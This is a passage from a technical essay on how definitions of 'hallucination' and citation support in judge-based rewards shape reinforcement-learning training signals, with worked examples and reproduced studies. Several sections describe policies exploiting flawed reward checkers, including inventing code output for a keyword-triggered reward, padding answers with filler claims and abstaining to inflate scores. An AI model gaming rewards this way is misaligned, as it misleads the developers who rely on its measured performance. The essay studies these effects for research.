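At the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), research teams test their search systems on the same tasks each year. For its 2024 track on answering with retrieved documents, Thakur and colleagues evaluated 45 submissions on 36 topics. Human annotators and GPT-4o graded each cited passage as giving full, partial or no support to its sentence. The prompt for GPT-4o included a suggested "according to the citation" test much like the one in AIS, but allowed a grade of partial support, which AIS excludes.

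The annotators graded 22 topics without seeing GPT-4o's grade. On the other 14, they saw its grade first and could change it. The published counts give the following rates under three definitions of support.

| Judge | Full support only | Partial support counts half | Full or partial support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans, from scratch (6,742 pairs) | 41% | 53% | 65% |
| GPT-4o, same pairs | 46% | 64% | 82% |
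| Humans, after seeing GPT-4o's grade (4,165 pairs) | 44% | 56% | 69% |
| GPT-4o, same pairs | 49% | 65% | 81% |

Moving from the strict to the lenient definition adds 24 percentage points to the human rate on the first set of topics and 36 points to GPT-4o's. The threshold also affects how similar the two judges look. The two rates differ by five points under the strict definition and by 17 under the lenient one, mainly because humans chose "no support" almost twice as often as GPT-4o did.

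In one case, a response about Taylor Swift said she had become "less naive and more discerning" about relationships. The cited article quoted a source who called her "way less naive" but didn't mention discernment. GPT-4o graded this as partial support. The human annotator graded it as no support, although the guidelines reserved "no support" for passages that don't support any part of the sentence. Some of the gap may come from annotators who didn't follow the written definition.

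The human and GPT-4o grades matched on 56% of the pairs that people graded from scratch. Given how often each grade was used, chance would produce about 34% agreement, so kappa is only about 0.33. Agreement rose to 72% when people saw GPT-4o's grade first, but some of them may have deferred to it. To study the disagreements, an independent person then graded 537 sampled pairs. This person agreed more with GPT-4o (a kappa of 0.27, for example) than with the original annotators (0.07). Thakur and colleagues take this as a sign that models can reliably replace people for this task. The result casts doubt on the human grades as a standard, but a kappa of 0.27 is weak evidence that GPT-4o's grades are right.

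To save money, the track graded only the first passage cited for each sentence. One sentence about Swift's relationship with John Mayer cited three passages but was graded as partially supported, because the first passage confirmed the age gap but not that she felt taken advantage of. The other two may have supported that claim. A DR Tulu judge would have read all three together, so it could have counted the same sentence as fully supported.

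A single paper can use several thresholds. The DR Tulu reward gives credit for partial support, but Shao and colleagues also include a report-checking prompt, which counts a claim as supported only if the source fully supports it. When only the source's title is available, however, the same prompt has an exception: the judge should accept the claim if the title suggests that the paper is likely to be relevant, which is more lenient than any rule in the table of rewards.

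### Changes in level and changes in ranking

GRPO compares each response with the others in its group, so a stricter definition has no effect on training if it lowers every score by the same amount. Likewise, raising the credit for partial support from 0.5 to 0.67 doesn't change the order of the responses if they all have the same share of partially supported claims.

Zhang and colleagues found that adding the connection check lowered the scores of three versions of a 30-billion-parameter model but didn't change their order. On questions with an average of 10.1 criteria each, the average number of criteria met fell from 6.6 to 5.2, from 6.2 to 4.5 and from 5.3 to 4.0.

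The order can change when responses differ in the kind of support they have. The following table compares four hypothetical responses. In the three middle columns, an uncited sentence counts as unsupported, as it did at TREC.

| Response | Full support only | Partial support counts half | Full or partial support | DR Tulu, mean of f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: one sentence fully supported, one unsupported | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
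| B: two sentences partially supported | 0.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| C: three sentences fully supported, three uncited sentences that need no citation | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| D: two sentences fully supported, one partially supported | 0.67 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.89 |

Response A scores higher than B under the strict definition, the same when partial support counts half, and lower under the other two. Because the definitions treat uncited sentences differently, C scores higher than D under DR Tulu's formula, which gives full marks to all of C's introductory and linking sentences, but lower under the other three. Reading several cited passages together can also change the order, since it raises the scores only of responses that spread their evidence over several sources. The rule in AttriCite can reverse any ranking based on support, because it does not measure support.

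Even a uniform change in the citation score can matter when that score is only part of the reward, because stretching the scores gives citations more influence relative to the other parts. The effect is small in DeepRubric, where a judge that upgraded every claim in a report from partial to full support would raise the total reward by 0.2 · 0.6 · 0.33, or about 0.04. That could still decide which of two otherwise equally good reports ranks higher.

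At TREC, human and GPT-4o grades produced similar rankings of the 45 submissions despite the disagreements over individual sentences. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was above 0.79, so the two judges put about nine in ten pairs of submissions in the same order if there were no ties. But each submission's score averages grades from many answers, which lets some errors cancel out. A training reward ranks single responses to the same prompt, with far fewer grades to average, so two judges that agree on the best system may still reward different responses.

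## How a change of definition changes the training signal

Four short responses to one question are enough to show how a new definition of a criterion changes the training signal.

### One question, three scores

Suppose a user asks who wrote *Frankenstein*, and the reference answer is "Mary Shelley". The policy produces four responses:

- **A:** "Mary Shelley."
- **B:** "Mary Shelley. The novel came out in 1818." The date is true but absent from the reference.
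- **C:** "Mary Shelley. The novel came out in 1848." The date is false.
- **D:** "I don't know."

A developer who wants to discourage hallucination could score responses in several ways. One score is 1 if the reference supports everything in the response, and another is 1 if nothing in the response is false. A third is the number of claims that a web search confirms, divided by the total number of claims plus one. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov et al., 2025) uses this third score as the first term of its reward. Adding one prevents division by zero when a response contains no claims.

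Each cell gives the score, followed by the advantage.

| Response | Nothing unsupported by the reference | Nothing false | Supported claims / (1 + all claims) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: correct and bare | 1 (+1.00) | 1 (+0.58) | 0.50 (+0.51) |
| B: true detail | 0 (−1.00) | 1 (+0.58) | 0.67 (+1.18) |
| C: false detail | 0 (−1.00) | 0 (−1.73) | 0.33 (−0.17) |
| D: abstention | 1 (+1.00) | 1 (+0.58) | 0.00 (−1.52) |

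All three scores reinforce A and discourage C, but B and D are each reinforced by some scores and discouraged by others. In this group, the reference-based score trains the policy to leave out true details and to abstain, while the claim-counting score trains it to add details and not to abstain. The "nothing false" score does not train the policy to prefer a correct answer to "I don't know".

The scores also differ in how strongly they discourage the false date. The claim-counting score barely does so, and the result depends on the other responses. If a second abstention replaced B, the claim-counting score would give C an advantage of +0.58, and training would reinforce the false date. The other two scores would give C an advantage of −1.73 in that group.

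B beats A on the claim-counting score only because of its added claim. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) points out that, at a fixed precision, this score rises with the number of claims. An entirely correct response scores 0.50 with one claim, 0.67 with two and 0.91 with ten. Under plain precision, A and B would both score 1.

### Differences that cancel

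Some differences between definitions have no effect on the update. Suppose a new definition turns every reward r in a group into α + βr, where β is positive. If the old group had mean m and standard deviation s, the new one has mean α + βm and standard deviation βs, so the new advantage is

(α + βr − α − βm) / (βs) = (r − m) / s

which is the old advantage. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, prove this for GRPO. The result is exact only without the small constant that implementations add to the denominator. The values of α and β can differ between prompts, but must be the same for every response to one prompt.

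Under this rule, two formulas that penalise faults differently can give the same advantages. Suppose a rubric gives 5 points for naming the right author and includes the item "contains a false claim" at −5. Mahmoud and colleagues award 5 points for avoiding the fault, whereas *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* subtracts 5 for committing it. If X is the points earned for the author and Y the points lost for false claims, the two rewards are (X + 5 − Y)/10 and (X − Y)/5. Each is a shifted and rescaled copy of the other, so both give A and B an advantage of +1 and C and D an advantage of −1.

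However, the subtracting version also limits the reward to between 0 and 1. If C is replaced with the response "Bram Stoker", which names the wrong author and makes a false claim, the formula of Mahmoud and colleagues gives the abstention an advantage of −0.30 and the wrong answer −1.51. The subtracting version would give the wrong answer a reward of −1, but the limit raises this to 0, the same as the abstention. Both then have an advantage of −1, so the training signal does not favor abstaining over guessing.

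Rescaling the rewards matters when the training method doesn't divide by their standard deviation. Chen and colleagues only subtract the group mean, so adding a constant to every reward still has no effect on the advantages, but multiplying every reward by β multiplies every advantage by β. This has much the same effect as changing the learning rate.

The effect of rescaling one criterion among several doesn't cancel out under either method. Suppose the reward sums two criteria, "answers the question" with weight 1 and "nothing unsupported by the reference" with weight w. A then scores 1 + w, B and C score 1 each, and D scores w.

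| Weight w | A | B and C | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | +1.00 | +0.33 | −1.67 |
| 1 | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| 2 | +1.51 | −0.90 | +0.30 |

Training reinforces extra detail, true or false, if w is below 0.5, and abstention if w is above 1.5. A developer can exceed 1.5 without changing any weights by including two rubric items that apply the same rule under different names. If each item has weight 1, w is effectively 2.

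### Criteria on which all responses agree

A criterion that gets the same verdict for every response in a group shifts all their rewards equally, so it cancels out too. Across three policies and four datasets, Yazdani and colleagues found that such criteria made up between 52.3% and 80.5% of all criteria. More than half of the judge's verdicts therefore had no influence on which responses a weighted sum reinforced.

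The definition can determine whether a criterion affects training at all. If the policy had produced only A, B and D, all three would have passed "nothing false", so that criterion would have provided no training signal, while the reference-based score would still have discouraged B. A very strict definition can also lose its effect. Under the faithfulness prompt, GPT-5.4 rejected 99% of Mistral's answers. If verdicts were independent, a judge with that rejection rate would reject every response in 92% of groups of eight, while a judge that rejected half would be unanimous in fewer than 1% of groups. Real responses to the same prompt resemble each other, so unanimity is more common than this calculation suggests.

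Yazdani and colleagues propose replacing the weighted sum with Rubric Response Theory (RRT), which borrows from the statistics of exam questions. RRT assumes that each response has a single underlying quality z, and that it meets a criterion with probability

P = Φ(a·(z − b))

Here b is the criterion's difficulty and a is its discrimination, or how sharply it separates good responses from poor ones. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A small network predicts a and b from the text of the prompt and the criterion, and is updated on new verdicts during training. The reward is the value of z that best fits all of the response's verdicts, assuming in advance that z is near zero for most responses.

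Two responses with equal points can receive different rewards, for example if one met a harder criterion. A criterion on which all responses get the same verdict can't separate two responses with identical verdicts throughout, but it can widen or narrow the gaps between responses that differ on other criteria.

With Qwen3.5-4B as the policy, RRT raised the share of criteria met by 1.7 percentage points over the weighted sum, averaged across four datasets. The change was −0.2 points with Qwen3.5-2B and +0.1 points with Llama-3.1-8B. Each condition had only one training run, so even the largest gain may partly reflect chance.

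RRT also assumes that better responses are more likely to meet every criterion. This assumption fails for the criterion "nothing unsupported by the reference" if good responses tend to include details that the reference lacks. Since RRT allows only positive discrimination, it can't represent a criterion that better responses fail more often. At most, it can give the criterion a discrimination near zero, which would leave it with almost no influence on the reward. Yazdani and colleagues suggest that a model that represents several kinds of quality could handle rubrics with such trade-offs.

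### Random errors

A judge that applies the intended definition can still make random mistakes. Suppose r is the correct verdict, 0 or 1, and the judge flips it with probability e. The expected reward is

(1 − e)·r + e·(1 − r) = e + (1 − 2e)·r

If a 0-or-1 reward is flipped with probability e = 0.1, a response that should receive 1 receives 0.9 on average, and one that should receive 0 receives 0.1. The ranking stays the same as long as e is below one half. At one half, all responses have the same expected reward, and above it the ranking reverses.

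Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, give the general form for a judge with false positive rate f₊ and false negative rate f₋:

expected reward = f₊ + J·r, where J = 1 − f₊ − f₋

The constant f₊ cancels when GRPO subtracts the group mean. Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't completely cancel the factor J, because random errors also change the standard deviation. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that the expected gap in advantage between good and bad responses is J divided by the standard deviation of the noisy rewards. If a quarter of the responses are bad, the gap is 2.31 without noise, 1.75 at an error rate of e = 0.1 and 0.40 at e = 0.4. Single updates are less reliable than these averages, since at e = 0.1 about a third of groups of four responses contain at least one wrong verdict.

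Rad and colleagues conclude from this model that random errors slow learning without changing its outcome, provided J is positive. They trained Qwen2.5-3B to write Python code, using randomly flipped rewards, and accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative. However, slower learning can still produce a worse model when the training budget is fixed. Gupta and Joshi note that at J = 0.3 the trained model scored 14.6 or 16.0, depending on the type of error, compared with 20.8 without errors.

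Tolerance for random errors also varies between models. According to Gupta and Joshi, Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0% on a mathematics test when the rewards for 40% of questions were flipped, close to its 75.9% without errors. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were flipped. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) disputes that this kind of training is robust, and argues that an earlier "noisy" dataset contained many correct labels. Training on a model's own wrong answers as labels lowered accuracy by up to 9.8 points. Such labels aren't random, since they repeat mistakes the model already tends to make.

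### Systematic errors

A difference in definition also has a systematic effect. If the developer intends "nothing false" but the judge applies "nothing unsupported by the reference", B's expected reward is 0 no matter how many groups the policy samples, while A and D always pass.

Overall error rates can hide this problem. The error counts that Valjakka and colleagues published for GPT-5.4, measured against human labels for factual correctness, give a J of about 0.23 under the faithfulness prompt and 0.73 under the factual-correctness prompt. Both values are positive, so the random-error model predicts that a policy would learn to avoid falsehoods under either prompt, but more slowly under the faithfulness prompt. However, GPT-5.4 wrongly rejects many answers with true details under the faithfulness prompt, so the policy would also learn to leave those details out.

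Changing the definition can also affect verdicts much more than random error does. When Yazdani and colleagues collected three verdicts from GPT-5.5 for each response and criterion, an average of 1.27% disagreed with the consensus. In the experiment by Valjakka and colleagues, changing the criterion altered about a third of GPT-5-mini's verdicts. The judges and tasks differ, so the comparison is only approximate.

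Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested how systematic errors affect training. Their policies, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, added and subtracted decimal numbers, and a program checked the answers. They then altered the checker in several ways:

- **Random flips** delayed learning but had little effect on the final result.
- **Rejecting correct answers in a common format** also delayed learning, because the policy first had to stop using the format.
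- **Rejecting every answer in English** caused a longer delay. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese.
- **Accepting any response with the word "Certainly"** made accuracy level off at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% under the correct checker.
- **Accepting any response with the word "python"** reduced accuracy to 0.6%. The policy wrote code and invented its output.

A definition that is stricter than intended resembles the format rule because the policy can satisfy it by avoiding certain content, such as details absent from the reference. In the arithmetic task, this did no harm, since a sum is equally correct in another format or language. Leaving out true details makes answers less useful if users want them, but a test that counts only false claims wouldn't detect this.

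A judge with a more lenient definition than intended, such as one that accepts every claim the source doesn't contradict, resembles the keyword rules. Egashira and colleagues found that the damage from keyword rules depended on how common the pattern was before training and on its conditional advantage, which is the average advantage a correct judge would give to responses with the pattern. In the *Frankenstein* group, if "nothing false" is the correct definition, adding a detail has a conditional advantage of −0.58, the average of B's +0.58 and C's −1.73.

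Common patterns with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse, while those with a positive one usually led to a plateau. A lenient definition may therefore do the most harm to a policy whose added details are mostly false. This inference extrapolates from arithmetic with yes-or-no rewards, and Egashira and colleagues leave rubric rewards to future work.

They also used the correct checker for some of the training steps. When they used it for one step in ten, learning was delayed instead of reaching a plateau, but preventing collapse required using it for one step in two. Even then, the policy usually kept producing the rewarded pattern alongside correct reasoning. The equivalent for a rubric would be to judge some batches by the intended definition, which requires the developer to have chosen one.

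Methods that correct for judge errors may not help with a wrong definition. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) estimates one false positive rate and one false negative rate from a small labelled sample, and assumes that errors depend only on whether a response is correct. A faithfulness judge breaks that assumption because its errors also depend on whether a correct response includes extra detail. RRT has a similar weakness. When Yazdani and colleagues corrupted verdicts on some criteria, RRT preserved the original advantages better than the plain share of criteria met. It did slightly worse when the judge was more lenient towards long responses, an error much like that of a definition that favours elaboration. A better judge would apply the wrong definition more consistently. Gupta and Joshi distinguish errors by the judge from errors in the rubric itself, and point out that a better judge fixes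 only the former.

### Distances between rewards

Counting changed verdicts shows that two definitions differ, but not how much the difference matters for training. Researchers have developed distances between reward functions to predict, without any training, what would happen if a policy optimised one reward instead of another. Subtracting one reward from the other doesn't give a suitable distance. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) observe in *STARC* that doubling a reward can produce a large difference even though it ranks all policies in the same order. A tiny reward and its negative differ very little but rank policies in opposite orders.

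The Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC) of Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, avoids both problems. It first removes differences that can't change which policy is best, and then calculates

distance = √((1 − ρ)/2)

where ρ is the correlation between the two rewards over a chosen sample of behaviour. Identical rewards have a distance of 0, uncorrelated rewards 0.71 and opposite rewards 1. If each response counts as a single action, the first step amounts to subtracting the average reward for each prompt, as GRPO does. The table applies this to the *Frankenstein* responses.

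| Scores compared | All four responses | Without the abstention |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing unsupported and nothing false | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Nothing unsupported and claim counting | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| Nothing false and claim counting | 0.67 | 0.26 |

"Nothing false" and the claim-counting score look almost unrelated when all four responses are included, but similar when the abstention is removed, because most of the difference between them is in how they rank abstaining against answering. A developer who measured the distance on responses from a policy that rarely abstains could conclude that the two scores are nearly interchangeable.

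Gleave and colleagues prove that a small EPIC distance limits regret, the reward lost by optimising one reward function instead of the other. The limit is looser if the optimised policies behave in ways that are rare in the sample. Training on a rubric can make rare responses common, for example when a policy starts to abstain on every hard question, and the guarantee may then be too loose to be useful. Sampling random text to cover more responses wouldn't solve this, because a judge's verdicts on such text may be meaningless. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) raises a similar objection, that EPIC can evaluate learned rewards on behaviour unlike their training data.

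STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) offers stronger guarantees. It removes every difference that can't affect the ranking of policies, scales both rewards to the same size and measures the remaining difference. Skalse and colleagues prove that this distance bounds the worst-case regret from above and below, so a small distance rules out a large loss and a large distance means that a large loss is possible. They show that EPIC provides neither bound under their definition of regret. Their proofs assume a finite set of situations and actions. A prompt has far too many possible responses to score them all, so a developer would again have to estimate the distance from a sample. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) explains that almost all pairs of reward functions are about 0.5 apart on one version of the STARC scale, so a distance of 0.5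 doesn't mean that two rewards half agree.

For rubrics, a simpler measure may be more useful, namely the correlation between the advantages that two versions of a rubric produce. Yazdani and colleagues calculated it for a full rubric and a subset of its criteria. Their best selection method left 21% of criteria unjudged while keeping the correlation at 95% on responses from trained policies. A developer could compare two definitions of "no hallucination" in the same way and repeat the measurement as the policy changes. A low correlation would show that the definitions push the policy in different directions, but the developer would still have to read the responses on which they disagree to find out which direction is better.

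Evidence on whether reward distances predict training results is mixed. Gleave and colleagues found that the EPIC distance predicted how well policies would do after training. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), which used simulated robotics and control tasks, the distance from a reference reward was almost uncorrelated with the benchmark score. The correlations were −0.08 and +0.08 on two sets of tasks, although they reached −0.4 and +0.4 on individual tasks.

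## What models learn under different factuality rewards

The *Frankenstein* example shows which responses a reward would reinforce in one small group. A model's behavior after thousands of such updates also depends on its training examples, the algorithm and the starting model, so measuring a definition's effect requires training models. Most factuality rewards for long answers adapt one of three evaluation methods, which count claims differently.

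### Three ways of counting facts

FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore all split a response into claims and check each one against retrieved evidence. As Amatya and colleagues explain, they differ in which claims they keep:

- **FActScore** divides biographies into single pieces of information and checks all of them.
- **SAFE** also covers other topics. It replaces vague references such as "he" with names, then drops claims that are irrelevant to the prompt.
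- **VeriScore** extracts only claims that evidence could settle. It has no relevance check, because its developers argued that SAFE's check also removes many verifiable claims.

If T claims remain and the evidence supports S of them, precision is S/T. A response with only one safe sentence can have perfect precision, so evaluators often add a measure of recall, min(1, S/K), where K is the number of supported claims they expect from a full answer. F1@K is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

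Suppose a biography contains 20 statements. Evidence supports 14 of them, four of which are off-topic. Of the other six, four have no evidence and two are opinions. If opinions count as unsupported unless they are removed, precision is 14/20 (0.70) under FActScore, 10/16 (0.63) under SAFE, which removes the off-topic statements, and 14/18 (0.78) under VeriScore, which removes the opinions. The choice of K has a larger effect, with VeriScore's F1 falling from 0.74 at K = 20 to 0.24 at K = 100. All three methods give a claim without evidence the same label as a false one.

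### Five methods on one model

Amatya and colleagues reproduced five published methods for making models more factual and then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each. FLAME trains on pairs of better and worse responses, and FactAlign on single responses labelled good or bad. KnowRL, FactGRPO and FAITH use reinforcement learning on newly sampled responses. FactGRPO comes from Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, whose claim-counting score is used in the *Frankenstein* example.

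| Method | What counts as factual | True but irrelevant claims | Abstention | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | Claims that retrieved text supports; the score is S/T | Full credit | No separate rule | No bonus for more claims |
| FactAlign | Responses with a SAFE F1@100 above the model's own average, plus a label for each sentence | SAFE drops them | No separate rule | Favours more supported claims, up to 100 |
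| KnowRL | Answers that match a gold answer: +2 if right, −1 if wrong | No check | +1 | No bonus |
| FactGRPO | Claims that web search supports; the main term is S/(T + 1) | Full credit in the main term; a judge can add 0.1 for a better response | No credit from the main term | Favours more claims at the same precision |
| FAITH | Answers that contain the gold answer or are contained in it | No check | Credit if the model seems not to know the answer | Short gold answers serve as training examples |

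KnowRL also gives points for format and partial credit for supported facts in the reasoning behind a wrong answer.

For short answers, Amatya and colleagues used 1,000 questions from SimpleQA and 817 from TruthfulQA, with GPT-4o as the grader. For long answers, they used 495 biography prompts and 253 fact-seeking instructions called Alpaca-Fact, and scored the responses with VeriScore.

| Model | Claims per biography | Biography precision | SimpleQA correct | SimpleQA abstained | TruthfulQA correct |
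|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 27.6 | 35.1% | 3.4% | 81.2% | 41.6% |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 33.8% | 3.2% | 85.1% | 42.4% |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 34.3% | 3.2% | 81.3% | 43.5% |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 28.1% | 3.2% | 82.2% | 40.3% |
| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 34.2% | 5.2% | 41.4% | 23.1% |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 37.4% | 4.9% | 0.0% | 17.0% |

No method gave a substantial gain over the untrained model. After Amatya and colleagues removed irrelevant claims, two improvements on biographies were statistically significant. FAITH's precision rose because its responses were about three words long. FactGRPO's F1 rose from 0.325 to 0.342, but this gain is not significant if K is 23 instead of 20.

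FAITH has the highest biography precision but is useless for writing biographies. It also never abstained on SimpleQA, although it was rewarded for appropriate refusals.

FactGRPO attempted 586 SimpleQA questions, compared with 188 for the untrained model. It gave 18 more correct answers and 380 more wrong ones, but still had the best summary score on this test, the harmonic mean of overall accuracy and accuracy on attempted questions. On TruthfulQA, however, it abstained more often than the untrained model, on 37% of questions compared with 11%.

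Its long answers often contain what Amatya and colleagues call filler claims, which are true but don't address the prompt. When asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, a version trained without the judge's bonus responded that it had no information about him, then explained what garden designers do and named some famous ones. This response scored 0.93 out of a maximum of 1 on the main term of the reward. It is effectively an abstention, but "I don't know" alone would have scored 0 on that term.

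FactGRPO's reward rises with the number of filler claims, but it is less clear that training on this reward produced them. Filler appears in 36% of FactGRPO's biographies, the lowest share among the methods with long answers; the highest is 46%. Removing irrelevant claims lowers biography precision by four points for FactGRPO and seven for the untrained model. On Alpaca-Fact, however, precision falls more for FactGRPO (15 points) than for the untrained model (13 points).

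KnowRL's long answers contain more claims than the untrained model's but fewer supported claims (11.3 per biography, compared with 12.0). Its reward assumes a short question with a gold answer. On open-ended prompts, the format and fact terms stop working, and only the correctness verdict provides a signal.

The team also tested the model that KnowRL's developers released, using the developers' own measure. On 500 SimpleQA questions, its accuracy rose from 2.00% before training to 5.71% after, which reproduces the published gain. But the measure excludes refusals, which rose from 10% to 93% of responses, so accuracy increased even though the number of correct answers fell from nine to two.

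### Training examples and rewards

These behaviours resemble what each reward scores highly, but most appeared before the reward was used. Every method except FactAlign starts by fine-tuning the model on example responses. For FAITH, this stage cut the average biography from 274 words to 3, and reinforcement learning left it at 3. FactGRPO's abstention rate on SimpleQA fell from 81.2% to 41.6% after fine-tuning and was 41.4% at the end of training. KnowRL's biography precision was 27.0% after fine-tuning and 28.1% at the end of training.

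Amatya and colleagues conclude that the examples fix the format and length of the answers, so the reward can change the scores only slightly. This weakens their other conclusion, that the models exploit their rewards. A definition can still influence the result through the examples. For FactGRPO, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues sampled ten responses per prompt and kept the one with the highest VeriScore precision as the example.

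The reinforcement learning was also short, with 400 steps for FactGRPO, about a tenth of the original training. Each method had only one run on the common model. In the original experiments, FactGRPO's average precision on six benchmarks rose from 45.0% to 55.9% after fine-tuning and to 68.1% after reinforcement learning. Shorter reinforcement learning could explain why the reproduction lacks the second gain, but not why it lacks the first. Amatya and colleagues fine-tuned on the released examples, but biography precision afterward was 35.3%, almost the same as before, so some other difference in training or scoring must contribute.

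KnowRL shows how much the result can depend on settings unrelated to the definition. If a model answers correctly with probability p, its expected correctness reward for attempting a question is

2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1

while abstaining earns 1. Abstaining is therefore better whenever p is below two thirds, which for a small model includes most SimpleQA questions. In four of the team's runs on KnowRL's original task, the policy ended up refusing 97–100% of questions. These runs either skipped the initial fine-tuning or used the learning rate in the released code, which is ten times the published one. A fifth run, with the fine-tuning and the published rate, refused only 0.2%.

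The five rewards also rank responses differently. Amatya and colleagues applied each reward to the responses of every model except FAITH, whose answers were too short to compare. Only the rewards of FactAlign and FactGRPO scored their own model's responses above the untrained model's, and FactGRPO's did so because all the other responses failed its format check. FLAME's reward ranked the untrained model above FLAME. The rewards of KnowRL and FAITH both scored FLAME's responses above the untrained model's, although none of the benchmarks did. Part of the difference between the rewards comes from format and length rather than truth, because they were built for different kinds of prompt.

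### How the measure changes the results

Each row of the table changes only how the same responses are scored.

| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Remove irrelevant claims | Precision of long answers falls by 4–7 points on biographies and 11–15 on Alpaca-Fact |
| Check biographies against the person's Wikipedia article instead of web search | Precision of long answers falls by about 20 points |
| Leave out responses without any claims | FAITH's precision on Alpaca-Fact rises from 10% to 78% |
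| Set K from a different group of models | F1@K changes by more than 0.1 |
| Replace GPT-4o with GPT-OSS-120B as the grader | Up to a third of TruthfulQA verdicts change |

Most of these effects are larger than the differences between the untrained model and the methods that still give long answers.

The ranking also depends on the evidence used to check claims. FLAME and FactGRPO have slightly lower biography precision than the untrained model with web search but higher precision with Wikipedia, where the difference is statistically significant for FactGRPO. KnowRL is significantly worse than the untrained model with either source. The Wikipedia passages support only two fifths of the claims that web search supports, so a reward based on them would penalise many claims that have good evidence elsewhere.

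To test the labels, two members of the team judged 300 claims without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. Where the two gave the same judgement, they agreed with VeriScore on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. As a reward, the same procedure would rarely reinforce an unsupported claim but would often penalise a supported one. The relevance filter has a similar bias. People agreed with its decision on 99% of the claims it kept and 55% of those it removed, so the true loss from irrelevant claims is probably smaller than the figure in the table.

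Repeating the scoring also adds noise. Two runs of claim extraction on the same responses produced identical lists for fewer than half of them.

### Supported claims or no contradictions

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) tested a simpler reward called Binary RAR (retrieval-augmented reward). A judge reads the whole response along with eight retrieved passages and returns 0 if it finds a contradiction and 1 if it doesn't. The paper defines a correct response as one fully supported by evidence, but under the judge's prompt, a response can include details that the passages don't mention and still get 1. An abstention also gets 1.

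The team compared this with a continuous reward, the share of claims that VeriScore labels as supported. In both cases, they trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO.

| Measure | Untrained | Continuous reward | Binary RAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims in long answers | 61.9% | 40.6% | 37.5% |
| Wrong short answers, abstention allowed | 60.6% | 42.3% | 27.6% |
| PopQA accuracy, abstention not allowed | 20.2% | 19.6% | 20.6% |
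| GPQA accuracy, abstention not allowed | 48.2% | 47.7% | 48.8% |
| AlpacaEval win rate | 54.7% | 42.2% | 53.9% |

PopQA contains questions about well-known and obscure subjects. AlpacaEval uses a judge model to compare a model's responses to general requests with those of a fixed baseline model.

Binary RAR shortened long answers without losing much correct detail. The average biography went from 30.0 claims to 13.6, while correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. The continuous reward led to more general, trivially true statements, which may explain why the AlpacaEval win rate of the model trained with it dropped.

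A response with more claims has more chances to lose the binary reward, which helps explain why answers became shorter. If each claim independently has a 5% chance of contradicting the evidence, a response with 13 claims gets the reward 51% of the time and one with 30 claims gets it 21% of the time. Under the continuous reward, adding claims of the same quality doesn't change the expected score.

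The model trained with Binary RAR abstained on 55% of PopQA questions and 28% of GPQA questions, whereas the untrained model rarely abstained. On PopQA, its accuracy on attempted questions rose from 22% to 40%, while the share of all questions answered correctly fell from about 20% to 18%. The model trained with the continuous reward gave wrong answers to 44% of PopQA questions. Since it answered about 20% correctly when it had to answer every question, it must have abstained on roughly a third. Accuracy when the models had to answer barely changed under either reward, so training made them abstain more often without reducing their knowledge.

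Binary RAR has the same loophole for invented details as DeepEval's faithfulness metric, but the policy doesn't seem to have used it, because the test counted unsupported claims as errors and their share fell. The documents may have helped, since the team found them by searching for the content of a reference response, which made them likely to cover the points the policy got wrong.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the definition, because the two rewards also differ in whether they score claims or whole responses, whether they give partial credit, and how much evidence the judge is given. The continuous run also stopped after 1,000 steps, half as many as Binary RAR, to limit damage to other abilities.

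Another team, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), reran the comparison in *Only Say What You Know*. They trained four models with both rewards, and the two rewards performed almost equally on average VeriScore F1 across five benchmarks.

| Model | Untrained | Continuous reward | Binary RAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.6 | 59.9 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 | 65.2 | 65.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.5 | 69.2 | 68.5 |
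| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.5 | 68.0 | 68.1 |

The choice of starting model made far more difference than the choice of reward, but these results don't directly contradict those of Chen, Asai and colleagues. The continuous reward in the rerun included extra terms for detail and relevance, which should discourage trivial statements. F1 also combines precision and recall, so a model that makes fewer but more reliable claims can score the same as one that makes more claims with more errors. For the same reason, F1 penalises abstention heavily. In one baseline, training Qwen3-4B to abstain lowered its score from 60.6 to 37.9.

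### Claims that the evidence doesn't settle

The continuous reward treats a claim that the evidence neither supports nor contradicts as a fault, while Binary RAR accepts it. In *The Hallucination Dilemma*, Li and Ng (2025) give each sentence of a model's reasoning +1 if the supplied evidence entails it, −1 if the evidence contradicts it and an intermediate score of 0 otherwise. They add the average of these scores to a reward for the final answer.

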